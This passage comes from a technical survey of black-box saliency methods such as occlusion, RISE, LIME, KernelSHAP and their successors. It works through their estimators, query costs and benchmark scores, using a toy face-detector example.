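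Fel and colleagues tested this on 1,000 sentences from IMDB film reviews, using two models that classify a review as positive or negative. One was BERT, a language model that they had fine-tuned for the task, and the other was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in sequence. They deleted up to 20 words per sentence, most important first, and tracked the prediction score. Lower is better:

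| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out one word | 0.531 | 0.440 |
| Sobol, signed | 0.598 | 0.461 |
| Sobol, unsigned | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Best gradient method | 0.682 | 0.529 |

Leaving out one word beat all the other methods on both models. Fel and colleagues attribute this to Sobol attribution's masks, which removed half the words on average and therefore often removed the words that supported the prediction. When they changed the masks to keep 90% of the words, the signed version's score on BERT improved from 0.598 to 0.553. Keeping 95% improved it to 0.527, about the same as the score for leaving out one word.

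The test favours small changes, since it starts from the complete sentence and removes at most 20 words. It is less informative about reviews that repeat the same judgement. If a review calls a film "superb", "moving" and "wonderful", deleting any one word may barely change the prediction, and all three would then get low scores for the same reason as the two eyes in the face detector.

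## Averaging random masks: RISE

Occlusion hides only one place at a time, so it assigns no importance to redundant regions. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) hides about half of the image in a new random pattern for each query. Some of these patterns show only one of a face's two eyes, so the score reflects how much that eye contributes without the other. But random patterns also introduce sampling error, which occlusion doesn't have.

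### From an average to a weighted sum

Petsiuk and colleagues define the saliency of a region as the expected target score when that region is visible:

Sᵢ = E[f(z) | zᵢ = 1],

where z is a random mask and f(z) is the score the model returns for the masked image. The idea is that scores tend to be high when a mask happens to show the important parts.

Written out, this expectation is the sum of f(z) × P(z | zᵢ = 1) over all masks. If p is the chance that a region is visible, the probability P(z | zᵢ = 1) is P(z)/p for a mask that shows region i and 0 for a mask that hides it. The expression zᵢP(z)/p covers both cases, so

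Sᵢ = (1/p) Σ f(z) zᵢ P(z) = E[f(z) zᵢ] / p.

A 7 × 7 grid has far too many masks for the full sum, so RISE draws N masks at random and uses their average:

Ŝᵢ = (1/(N × p)) × Σₙ f(zₙ) zₙᵢ,

where zₙ is the nth mask and zₙᵢ is its value for region i. In practice this means multiplying each mask by the score it received, adding up the results, and dividing by N and by the mean mask, p.

Every RISE query contributes to the estimate for every region, whereas an occlusion query measures the effect of only one window. No mask depends on an earlier result, so all the queries can run at the same time, a property Sarpong and Commey call "embarrassingly parallel".

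### How RISE draws its masks

For a 224 × 224 image, RISE makes each mask in three steps:

1. Draw a 7 × 7 grid of ones and zeros, with a probability of 0.5 for each. The coarse grid leaves 2^49 possible masks instead of 2^50,176, and it avoids the erratic responses that pixel-level masks can cause.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values. This avoids sharp edges in the masked image and makes the final map smooth.
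3. Crop a 224 × 224 window at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction, so that the cell boundaries fall in different places from one mask to the next.

RISE then multiplies the image by the mask, which turns hidden pixels black and dims those with values between 0 and 1.

*Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) shows that without the third step, the grid leaves a visible imprint on the map, even if the masks are blurred. Fixed boundaries can also cut through an object and make it harder to recognise. In a photograph of several goldfish, a boundary through the most salient fish lowered its saliency below that of another fish.

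The interpolation complicates the definition of saliency. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that we have to ignore the enlargement step to describe RISE's estimand as the mean score with a pixel visible, because enlargement leaves many pixels only partly visible. Dimmed pixels can still be informative. Sakowicz darkened 50 ImageNet photographs and found that 40% of the original brightness was enough to restore the top class in 90% of them. A mask with an average value of 0.5 may therefore leave more than half of the image recognisable.

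### The eyes get credit, and so does the background

In the four-region example, f = 0.1 + 0.4A + 0.4 max(B, C). When A is visible, the score is 0.5, plus 0.4 if at least one eye is visible. The chance of that is ¾, so the average is 0.8. When B is visible, the score is 0.5, plus 0.4 if A is visible, so the average is 0.7. The same is true of C. D has no effect, so its average is the mean over all masks, 0.6.

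| Region | Occlusion | RISE | RISE minus the mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (mouth) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B (one eye) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| C (other eye) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| D | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The eyes now correctly rank above the background. But D has a saliency of 0.6 despite being irrelevant, because every region's saliency includes the mean score.

This constant differs from one image to the next. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) includes RISE maps of traffic signs. Values ranged from 0.016 to 0.023 in one map and from 0.375 to 0.550 in another, so no single threshold could separate relevant from irrelevant pixels in both.

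They solve this by subtracting the mean score when the region is hidden from the mean score when it is visible. In the formula, zᵢ/p becomes (zᵢ − p)/(p(1 − p)). The four regions then score 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. A negative value means that showing the region lowers the target score. For example, in a photograph that the classifier labelled "suit", the area around the necktie had negative values.

On this corrected scale, A scores 0.4 whatever p is, but B and C each score 0.4 × (1 − p), which is 0.36 for p = 0.1 and 0.04 for p = 0.9. When most of the image is visible, the other eye is usually visible too and can substitute for a hidden one, so the scores of B and C approach the zeros that occlusion gives.

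The choice of p can also change which parts of a real photograph stand out. Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, compared a photograph of a car with the caption "a bicycle". The map highlighted the wheels when masks showed 1% to 10% of the image, but the body of the car when they showed 20% to 90%. A wheel in the photograph could belong to a bicycle only if the rest of the car is hidden.

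Sakowicz recommends showing 20% to 50% of the image. When a much larger share was visible, the dog's eyes and snout had the lowest saliency in the map for a bull mastiff. These features also raised the probabilities of "pug" and "Shih-Tzu", which lowered the probability of "bull mastiff" because softmax probabilities add up to 1.

### What the constant costs

The constant also adds noise. Suppose RISE draws only four masks for the face detector:

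| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B | 0.9 |
| A, D | 0.5 |
| C, D | 0.5 |
| B, C, D | 0.5 |

With N × p = 2, the estimates are 0.7 for A, 0.7 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.75 for D. D, the background, has the highest estimate because it was visible by chance in three masks instead of the expected two, and each appearance added at least 0.5 to its total.

Subtracting the mean score, 0.6, from each score fixes this. The estimates become 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.15, and D drops to last place. They are still rough, since B and C should be equal, but an extra appearance no longer raises a region's estimate by itself.

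We can calculate how many queries this saves. To rank A above D, RISE has to detect the difference between their saliencies, 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Each query contributes 2f × (A − D) to the estimate of this difference, where the 2 is 1/p. The contribution is zero if the mask shows both regions or neither. The other cases are:

| Mask | Probability | Score f | Contribution | Contribution using f − 0.6 |
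|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visible, D hidden, no eye | 1/16 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| A visible, D hidden, at least one eye | 3/16 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| D visible, A hidden, no eye | 1/16 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| D visible, A hidden, at least one eye | 3/16 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.2 |

Both versions average 0.2, because A and D are visible equally often and the subtracted constant cancels out. The mean of the squared contributions is 0.86 for the plain version and 0.14 for the centred one. Subtracting the square of the mean, 0.04, gives variances of 0.82 and 0.10 respectively.

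If one contribution has variance v, the average over N independent masks has a standard error of √(v/N), so the number of queries needed is v divided by the square of the desired standard error. For a standard error of 0.05, the plain version needs 0.82/0.0025 = 328 queries, and the centred version needs 0.10/0.0025 = 40. With only 40 queries, the plain version would rank the background above the mouth about 8% of the time, while the centred version would almost never do so.

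Centring takes no extra queries, because the average score of the masks already drawn can replace the true mean. This multiplies all the differences by 1 − 1/N, which does not change the ranking. Another simple fix is to divide each region's total by the number of masks that showed it, instead of by the expected number. In this example, that would need about 56 queries.

The similar-looking correction by Hatakeyama and colleagues does not have the same benefit, because it subtracts p from the mask but leaves the score unchanged. For any given set of masks, the corrected map equals the RISE map minus the mean score, with the result divided by 1 − p. The subtraction shifts every region by the same amount and the division rescales them all equally, so the ranking stays the same and the noise is just as large relative to the differences between regions. The corrected map is easier to read, but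 to save queries the user has to centre the scores as well.

The saving on real images depends on the size of the constant relative to the differences in the map. With p = 0.5 and unblurred masks, a constant c adds noise of about c/√N to each region. The traffic sign's map has values from 0.375 to 0.550, and c is roughly 0.46. The added noise would be about 0.02 (12% of the map's range) with 500 masks and about 0.005 (3%) with 8,000, so centring is most useful on small budgets.

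The 1/√N law holds up well in practice. Meijer and Bos repeated their maps with different random masks and measured how much each pixel's value varied. For a photograph of a bee compared with one of a fly, the standard deviation was 0.139 with 100 masks, 0.064 with 500 and 0.031 with 2,000. Starting from the figure for 100 masks, the law predicts 0.062 with 500 and 0.031 with 2,000. On a weather model, *GeoXplain* (2026) found that the correlation between independent RISE maps rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024.

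### Settings and results

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, numbers that they chose empirically. These are their deletion and insertion scores on ImageNet, followed by those from a rerun by Sakowicz on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with the same grid and the same numbers of masks:

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
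|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| Occlusion | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |
| RISE, rerun by Sakowicz | 0.0988 | 0.6582 | 0.0880 | 0.5971 |

In the original comparison table, RISE had the best score in every column, but on ResNet50 it used 8 times as many queries as LIME and 18 times as many as occlusion. The table therefore doesn't show which method would score best with the same number of queries.

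The rerun shows that comparing scores across papers is risky. Its deletion scores were better than the original ones, but its insertion score on ResNet50 was 0.0685 lower, which is more than the gap between RISE and occlusion in the original table. Sakowicz ruled out several explanations, including the rerun's lower numerical precision, but never found the cause.

RISE also did well in the pointing game, which checks each map's peak against a hand-drawn box. Petsiuk and colleagues compared it with five white-box methods on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MSCOCO. The strongest rivals were CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that only works with certain network designs, and c-MWP, which traces the evidence for a class backwards through the network. The figures are percentages:

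| Network | Photographs | RISE | c-MWP | CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | PASCAL VOC | 87.33 | 80.00 | – |
| VGG16 | MSCOCO | 50.71 | 49.60 | – |
| ResNet50 | PASCAL VOC | 88.94 | 89.20 | 90.60 |
| ResNet50 | MSCOCO | 55.58 | 57.4 | 58.4 |

RISE ranked first on VGG16 and a close third on ResNet50. The comparison included no other black-box method, so these results don't show whether thousands of random masks locate objects better than a few hundred occlusion windows.

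In the failure cases that Petsiuk and colleagues show, RISE finds the more important features but also leaves noise across the background. They say this happens especially when the objects in a photograph differ in size, and attribute it partly to sampling error.

They suggested that "intelligently sampling fewer number of random masks" might reduce the computation, and left this to future work. Many users still run RISE with thousands of masks, as Jia and colleagues did for their industrial photographs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes thousands as typical and suggests batching, parallel processing or stratified sampling, which spreads the masks more evenly over the possible masks. Of these, only stratified sampling could reduce the number of queries.

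### Correlation instead of a weighted sum

*Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024) describes CorrRISE, a method for systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. CorrRISE blacks out ten random squares in one photograph and records the system's similarity score for the two faces. After 1,000 such masks, it computes the Pearson correlation between each pixel's mask values and the similarity scores. The correlation formula subtracts the mean from both, so no separate centring step is needed. Positive values mark areas that make the faces look alike, and negative values mark areas that make them look different.

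A Pearson correlation subtracts the mean from both quantities and divides by their standard deviations. In the four-region example, the correlations are 0.76 for A, 0.38 for B and C, and 0 for D. If all regions are visible equally often, the ranking is the same as in a centred RISE map.

On LFW, a standard collection of face photographs, CorrRISE had a deletion score of 23.4 and an insertion score of 87.2 for matching pairs, compared with 34.5 and 82.8 for an adapted version of RISE. These scores are areas under a curve of the system's accuracy, in percent, so they are not comparable with the ImageNet scores above. The two methods may have used different masks, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the correlation. Changing the values inside the hidden squares moved CorrRISE's deletion score by at most 1.2 points, so the choice of values explains little of the 11-point gap in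 deletion scores.

Using more than 100 masks improved CorrRISE only slightly. Its deletion score on LFW was 24.8 with 100 masks, 23.6 with 500, 23.4 with 1,000 and 23.3 with 1,500. Even with 100 masks, it performed much better than the adapted RISE.

It did much worse at explaining why two faces do not match. Its deletion score for these maps on LFW was 79.6, while the best gradient method scored 45.0. Lu and colleagues explain that two different faces have low similarity to begin with, so hiding part of one hardly changes it. They improved the score to 63.7 by also testing a copy of the first face in which pixels from the second replace the visible areas, which takes another query per mask.

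### Keeping only the extreme masks

Meijer and Bos had an extreme case of the constant problem. Their method, Distance Explainer, explains why a model places two items close together or far apart in its embedding space. In this space, each item is a list of numbers, and similar items should have similar lists. They first weighted each mask by the distance between the masked item and the reference item, as RISE would. But the distances typically differed by less than 0.0001, so all the masks had practically the same weight. Exaggerating the differences with an exponential function required separate tuning for each pair of items, and often left too few masks with much influence.

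Distance Explainer instead ranks the masks by distance. It keeps the 10% with the largest distances and the 10% with the smallest, adds up each group without weights, and subtracts one sum from the other. Because only the order of the distances matters, the constant disappears and the method is insensitive to a few extreme values.

With the default of 1,000 masks, however, the user makes 1,000 queries and the map uses only 200 of them. If the distances follow a normal distribution and each region has a small effect, the map is about 62% as efficient as a centred average of all the masks, so it needs about 1.6 times as many queries for the same precision. Keeping 27% at each end would raise the efficiency to about 81%, and keeping 50% would lower it again to 64%. These differences are small enough to be consistent with Meijer and Bos's finding that the maps barely changed when they kept more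 than 10%.

In the paper's experiments, the method gives plausible and fairly stable maps, which lose their structure when the model's weights are scrambled. The experiments don't show that it needs fewer queries than RISE. Subtracting the mean distance before weighting the masks would be an obvious alternative, but the paper doesn't report testing it.

### Voronoi-shaped masks

Sakowicz's method, VRISE, keeps RISE's weighted average but changes the masks. It scatters random points over the image and assigns every pixel to the nearest one, which divides the image into irregular polygons called Voronoi cells. It uses many different sets of polygons for each saliency map, so it doesn't need RISE's random shift. Sakowicz hoped that irregular shapes would fit objects better than large squares do.

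In the test on 50,000 photographs, VRISE improved the deletion score on ResNet50 from 0.0988 to 0.0917 and the insertion score from 0.6582 to 0.6659, but its accuracy in the pointing game fell from 87.3% to 86.0%. The results on VGG16 followed the same pattern.

The gains were larger with coarse masks. In a smaller test on 200 photographs, with 4,000 masks and half of the cells visible, switching from 16 squares to 16 polygons improved the deletion score from 0.1257 to 0.1091 and pointing accuracy from 71% to 76%. But with that many queries, using a finer grid helps more than changing the shape of the cells. RISE with 81 squares had a deletion score of 0.0928 and a pointing accuracy of 86%.

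The same test also recorded scores at smaller budgets. These are averages over eight settings for the 142 photographs that contained a single object:

| Masks | RISE deletion | VRISE deletion | RISE insertion | VRISE insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1250 | 0.1113 | 0.6158 | 0.6187 |
| 250 | 0.1108 | 0.0990 | 0.6393 | 0.6455 |
| 500 | 0.1051 | 0.0933 | 0.6509 | 0.6589 |
| 1,000 | 0.0976 | 0.0918 | 0.6611 | 0.6684 |
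| 4,000 | 0.0910 | 0.0876 | 0.6704 | 0.6780 |

Increasing the number of RISE masks from 100 to 1,000 gave about four fifths of the improvement gained by increasing it to 4,000. VRISE seems to save many queries only when judged by deletion. With 250 masks, its deletion score was close to that of RISE with 1,000, but its insertion score was worse than that of RISE with 500. Repeated VRISE maps were also slightly less alike than repeated RISE maps, so the polygons did not reduce the sampling error. They seem to change the quantity being estimated in a way that improves the deletion score.

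VRISE also guarantees that no mask shows or hides the whole image, since such a mask can't help distinguish one region from another. If each of d cells is shown with probability p, the chance of drawing such a mask is p^d + (1 − p)^d. This is 39% for a 3 × 3 grid with p = 0.1, but about 4 in a quadrillion for RISE's usual 7 × 7 grid with p = 0.5, where the guarantee would make practically no difference. In a test with masks that showed 12.5% of the cells, it made the maps converge about 2.5% faster on average.

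## Fitting a linear model to the masked queries: LIME and KernelSHAP

In the four-mask example, RISE gave its highest score to D, the background, because D happened to be visible in three of the four masks. A linear regression on the same queries can correct for such accidents. It models the target score as a sum of contributions from the visible regions,

f(z) ≈ β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d,

and chooses the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error

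Σₙ w(zₙ) × (f(zₙ) − β₀ − Σᵢ βᵢzₙᵢ)².

The coefficients β₁ to β_d are the saliency map. LIME and KernelSHAP, the two best-known methods of this kind, differ mainly in the weights w.

Suppose we also query the fully hidden image (0.1) and the intact image (0.9), and require the linear model to match both exactly. The same four masks then give:

| Region | RISE | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| A (mouth) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
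| B (one eye) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C (other eye) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.75 | 0 |

The mask that shows A and D scores 0.5. Since 0.1 + 0.4 already accounts for this score, D gets no credit for appearing with A.

The result is partly luck, and most other sets of four masks would give a less accurate map. Even this set gives a bad map without the query on the intact image. The regression then has four unknown coefficients and four masks, and it matches every score exactly with 0.8 for A, 0 for B, 0.8 for C and −0.4 for D. A perfect fit can still produce a bad map because the coefficients absorb interactions that a sum cannot represent.

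### How many queries a regression needs

A linear model of d regions has d + 1 coefficients, so it needs at least d + 1 queries, or 50 for a 7 × 7 grid. If the regions do not interact, 50 suitably different masks recover every region's effect exactly. In the same situation, comparing mean scores takes about 4,800 masks to get within 10%, because the other 48 cells add noise to each estimate. Regression removes this noise by estimating all the effects together.

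Interactions reduce the advantage of regression. In the four-region example, the comparison of means needed about 75 masks to bring the standard error of A's effect down to 0.04, while a regression needs about 30. It still needs that many because the interaction between the eyes acts as noise in the linear model.

With fewer than d + 1 queries, infinitely many maps fit the scores equally well, so the software needs a rule for choosing one. A common rule is to take the map with the smallest coefficients, which spreads credit evenly over regions that the masks never separated. LASSO regression instead adds a penalty of λ Σ|βᵢ| to the squared error, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. If only s regions matter, the theory of sparse recovery suggests that a small multiple of s × log(d/s) queries can be enough. For 10 important cells out of 784, s × log(d/s) is about 44. But if the evidence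 is spread over half the image, LASSO will still return a map with a few bright cells, and their locations may depend on the masks.

Masks that tend to show the same regions together also waste queries. If two cells are both visible or both hidden in 90% of masks, instead of the 50% expected by chance, estimating either cell's effect to the same precision takes about 2.8 times as many queries.

### LIME

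Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. For images, it divides the image into superpixels, shows each one with probability ½, and gives more weight to masks that show more of the image. The weights have the form exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the masked and the original input and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. In the standard image software, D is 1 minus the square root of the visible share, and the default weight is exp(−8D²). A mask that shows three quarters of the superpixels gets a weight of 0.87, compared with 0.50 for half and 0.14 for a quarter.

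In the four-region example, weighting all 16 masks equally gives coefficients of 0.4 for A, 0.2 each for B and C, and 0 for D, the same as the corrected RISE scores. LIME's weights lower the coefficients for B and C to 0.12 each, because the heavily weighted masks usually show both eyes.

Sarpong and Commey class LIME as a method defined by its choice of local neighbourhood around the input. With many superpixels, however, the default weights hardly make the explanation more local. With 50 superpixels, nearly all masks leave between 36% and 64% of them visible, and the weights raise the average visible share only from 50% to about 52%. LIME then describes how the model behaves when about half the image is missing, much as RISE does.

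The original LIME method also limits the explanation to K regions, which it selects with LASSO before fitting an ordinary weighted regression to them. This makes the explanation easier to read, but a small K can hide regions that matter.

**The saliency map depends on the segmentation.** Three segmentations of the face detector's input give different maps, each correct for its own regions. If one superpixel covers both eyes, it gets a coefficient of 0.4 and ties with the mouth. If each eye has its own superpixel, each gets 0.2 with equal weights and ranks below the mouth. If one eye shares a superpixel with the background, the whole superpixel gets 0.2, including pixels that don't affect the detector's score.

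**The map also depends on the random seed.** Unless the user fixes the seed, each run draws new masks. With 20 masks and equal weights, the coefficients in the four-region example have standard errors of about 0.05. Since B and C have the same true coefficient, chance decides which eye ranks higher. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, note earlier reports that LIME varies a lot when it uses too few samples. Fixing the seed makes the map reproducible but not more accurate.

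BayesLIME, which Slack and colleagues introduced in 2021, estimates this uncertainty from a single set of queries. It replaces LIME's regression with a Bayesian one, which starts from a prior that favours small coefficients and returns a probability distribution for each coefficient. The covariance of the coefficients is proportional to

s² × (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹,

where Z holds one mask per row, W holds the proximity weights and s² measures how badly the linear model misses the observed scores. The interval for a region is therefore wide if there are few masks, if the region usually appears together with another one, or if interactions make the linear fit poor. It shows how much the map might change with new masks. It cannot show how much the map would change with a different segmentation or fill value.

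### KernelSHAP and the Shapley value

LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017) found weights for which the regression returns the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. Imagine revealing the regions of a hidden image one at a time, in random order. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score at the moment it appears, over all possible orders:

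φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × (f(S with i) − f(S)).

The sum runs over all sets S of regions that do not include i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The factor in square brackets is the probability that exactly the regions in S appear before i.

In the four-region example, A adds 0.4 whenever it appears, so its value is 0.4. B adds 0.4 if it appears before C, which happens in half of the orders, and nothing otherwise, so its value is 0.2. C's value is also 0.2, for the same reason. D never adds anything, so its value is 0. Shapley values always sum to the score of the intact image minus that of the fully hidden one, which is 0.8 here.

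Shapley values match the equal-weight regression here because the only interaction involves two regions. If five regions contained the same cue, and showing one or more of them raised the model's score by a total of 0.4, each would have a Shapley value of 0.08. A regression on masks that show each region with probability ½ would give each only 0.025, because at least one of the other four is nearly always visible. Shapley values are therefore less likely to hide evidence that appears in many places.

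For a mask that shows k of the d regions, the weight that produces Shapley values is

w(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ],

where C(d, k) is the number of masks of that size. For d = 4, this is ¼ for masks that show one or three regions and ⅛ for masks that show two. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, which means that the model must match the fully hidden and intact images exactly, as in the first example.

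Applying these weights to LIME's masks would waste most of the queries, because the few masks that show the fewest or the most cells would dominate the fit. On a 7 × 7 grid, masks that show each cell with probability ½ nearly always show between 14 and 35 cells, but 23% of the total weight belongs to masks that show or hide just one. KernelSHAP instead draws masks in proportion to their weights and then fits an unweighted regression.

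Covert and Lee tested how much the regression contributes by comparing KernelSHAP with an unbiased variant. The variant uses the expected frequency with which regions appear together, rather than their frequency in the masks drawn. RISE similarly divides by the expected number of appearances. On four tabular datasets, the variant needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as KernelSHAP to reach the same error, and KernelSHAP's bias was negligible.

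### Pairing each mask with its complement

Covert and Lee's main improvement is to query each mask together with its complement, which shows exactly the regions that the mask hides. For the face detector, the mask showing A and B scores 0.9 and its complement, showing C and D, scores 0.5. The difference, 0.4, equals the Shapley values of A and B minus those of C and D (0.4 + 0.2 − 0.2 − 0).

This works for every pair of masks if the model has no interactions among three or more regions. Suppose two regions add c to the score only when both are visible, so each has a Shapley value of c/2. If one mask in the pair shows both regions and the other hides both, the difference between the two scores includes c, the sum of the regions' values. If each mask shows one of the regions, neither score includes c, and the regions' values cancel. Each pair of masks gives one exact equation, so d pairs with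 linearly independent equations determine the whole map. That takes 2d queries, including those on the intact and fully hidden images. For a 7 × 7 grid, this is 98 queries, compared with more than 1,200 for occlusion that also hides every pair of cells.

*PolySHAP* (2026) proves that paired KernelSHAP is equivalent to fitting a model with a separate term for every pair of regions. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to interactions of any size. It splits the score into an odd part, which is half the difference between the scores of a mask and its complement, and an even part, which is half their sum. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and pairing keeps the even part from affecting the fit.

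On Covert and Lee's four datasets, plain KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples as the paired version, and about 9 times as many on average. None of these datasets contained images, so the saving may differ for an image classifier.

Pairing can also make estimates worse. If the regions do not interact, the scores of a mask and its complement always have the same sum, so after the first pair, the second query of each pair gives no new information. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing benefits KernelSHAP, but *Adalina* (2026) shows that it can increase the error of other sampling estimators if the two halves of a pair tend to have values of opposite sign. In tests by Fumagalli and colleagues with 10,000 queries, paired sampling did better than unpaired sampling on every dataset, so pairing is a sensible default when using regression to estimate Shapley values.

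### Drawing every mask size equally often

KernelSHAP's choice of masks is reasonable but not the most efficient. On a 7 × 7 grid, 23% of its draws show only one cell or hide only one. There are only 98 such masks, so 500 independent draws would include more than 40 repeats of them, each returning a score the explainer already has. The widely used SHAP library reduces this waste by querying all masks of a given size when the budget allows.

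Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, sample masks by leverage score instead. Each mask is a row in the regression, and its leverage score measures how much the fit depends on that row because no other rows can replace it. They prove that a mask showing k of the d regions has a leverage score of 1/C(d, k). The scores of all masks of one size therefore add up to 1, so their method, Leverage SHAP, draws every size from 1 to d − 1 equally often. On the 7 × 7 grid, the share of masks that show or hide exactly one cell falls from 23% to about 4%. Leverage SHAP also pairs each mask with its complement and avoids repeats.

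With on the order of d log d + d/ε queries, the fitted model's weighted squared error is, with high probability, at most 1 + ε times that of the best linear fit. The error in the Shapley values also depends on how well a linear model can fit the scores, so strong interactions still increase the number of queries needed.

Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP on eight tabular datasets. On average, its squared error was about half that of the SHAP library's optimised KernelSHAP. Squared error is usually inversely proportional to the number of queries, so the optimised KernelSHAP would need roughly twice as many queries to match it. Much of the improvement over plain KernelSHAP comes from pairing, which alone cut Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of about four or more.

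### Correcting a more flexible model

A linear model leaves all the interactions unexplained. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) replaces it with boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. An algorithm can calculate the Shapley values of such trees exactly, without further queries to the original model.

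The trees only approximate the original model g, so their Shapley values may be wrong. But Shapley values are additive, so if t is the tree model, φ(g) = φ(t) + φ(g − t). The method calculates the first term exactly and estimates the second from the differences between the observed and predicted scores. To keep the masks used for training separate from those used for the correction, it divides the masks into ten groups, trains the trees on nine and uses the tenth for the correction, then repeats this for every group. The estimates are unbiased even if the trees predict poorly, and their error shrinks as the predictions improve.

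With 40 queries per feature, the tree version's average squared error over eight tabular datasets was 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's and 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's. These results may favor the tree version, because for datasets with at least 30 features, the model being explained was a random forest, which is also made of trees. With small query budgets, the tree version did worse than KernelSHAP.

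Fumagalli and colleagues tested these estimators on a vision transformer, with each image divided into 16 patches, and on a language model that classifies excerpts of 14 tokens from film reviews. Both inputs are small enough to calculate the true Shapley values from every mask. Their own method, OddSHAP, uses boosted trees to find the important interactions and then fits a regression to the odd part of the score. The mean squared errors, multiplied by 100,000, were:

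| Method | Image, 1,705 queries | Text, 1,440 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over random orders | 12 | 62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| OddSHAP | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Regression-adjusted trees | 1.0 | 3.1 |

Few people would notice these differences in a heatmap, because Leverage SHAP's typical error on the images was only about 0.006 per patch, compared with 0.003 for the best method. The budget was also large, at more than 100 queries per patch. With fewer than 10 queries per region (490 for a 7 × 7 grid), OddSHAP returns the Shapley values of its trees. Its results are then similar to those of the regression-adjusted method or Leverage SHAP, so the simpler paired regression is still competitive at small budgets.

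All of these methods fix their sampling rule before seeing any scores. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses masks using the scores from earlier queries. This gives lower average error in the same total time if a query takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand queries are enough.

### Looking for a few strong interactions

For some predictions, the interactions are more informative than the individual scores. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a review containing "never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately gave positive scores to "never" and "fails", while SPEX identified the double negative. When a vision-language model described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball, SPEX found that the patches showing the dog and the ball contributed more together than separately. Different parts of the dog were partly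 redundant, like the eyes in the face detector.

SPEX writes the score as a sum of terms, one for every possible set of regions, and assumes that only a few are large. In the face detector, 5 of the 16 terms are nonzero: a constant, one each for A, B and C, and one for B and C together. The masks follow a pattern that adds the terms together in groups. If a group contains only one large term, the changes in that term's sign when the masks are shifted show which regions it involves. SPEX decodes these sign changes with an error-correcting code, which tolerates some noise, so it doesn't have to try every set of regions.

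SPEX scales to about 1,000 features, but with the settings used in the experiments, it needs more than 20,000 queries for a small grid of 49 regions, several times as many as RISE usually uses. Kang and colleagues also warn that it can fail if the model depends on many interactions.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of queries about tenfold. They observed that when a large set of regions has a strong interaction, its smaller subsets usually do too. Boosted trees are good at finding such hierarchies, so ProxySPEX trains them on ordinary random masks and extracts the largest terms.

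One of the four tests used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and treated image patches and caption words as 60 to 85 features. With roughly 700 to 1,100 queries per example, ProxySPEX predicted the scores of new masks better than LASSO, and its lead grew with more queries. It also found sets of features whose removal changed the output more. These results are good evidence that the interactions are real and useful, but weaker evidence for using ProxySPEX to make an ordinary heatmap, which has to reduce those interactions to one number per region.

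### Using only neighbouring regions

C-Shapley (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2019) saves queries by assuming that a region interacts mainly with its neighbours. It measures a region's effect only within small connected groups, such as adjacent words or patches, so the number of queries for a text grows linearly with its length. But if two redundant cues are far apart, it never tests them together and credits each as if the other were absent.

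## Estimating a smoothed gradient from few queries: LEG and LEG-TV

Occlusion, RISE and KernelSHAP all hide regions completely. Another approach is to change the pixels slightly and measure how much the target score changes. With white-box access, one backward pass gives this information as the gradient. *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation* (Luo, Barut and Jin, 2021) proposes a way to estimate a smoothed gradient from queries alone and gives a theorem about how many queries it takes.

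Slight changes need no fill value, but the gradient only shows how the score would respond if a cell became a little brighter or darker. It may be a poor guide to what would happen if the cell were missing.

### The best linear fit under small noise

Luo and colleagues call their estimand the linearly estimated gradient, or LEG. If x₀ is the image and z is random noise with a mean of zero, LEG is the map g that minimises

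E[(f(x₀ + z) − f(x₀) − g·z)²],

where g·z is the sum of each cell's saliency times its noise. LEG is therefore the linear function that best predicts how the noise changes the score. Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives a closed form:

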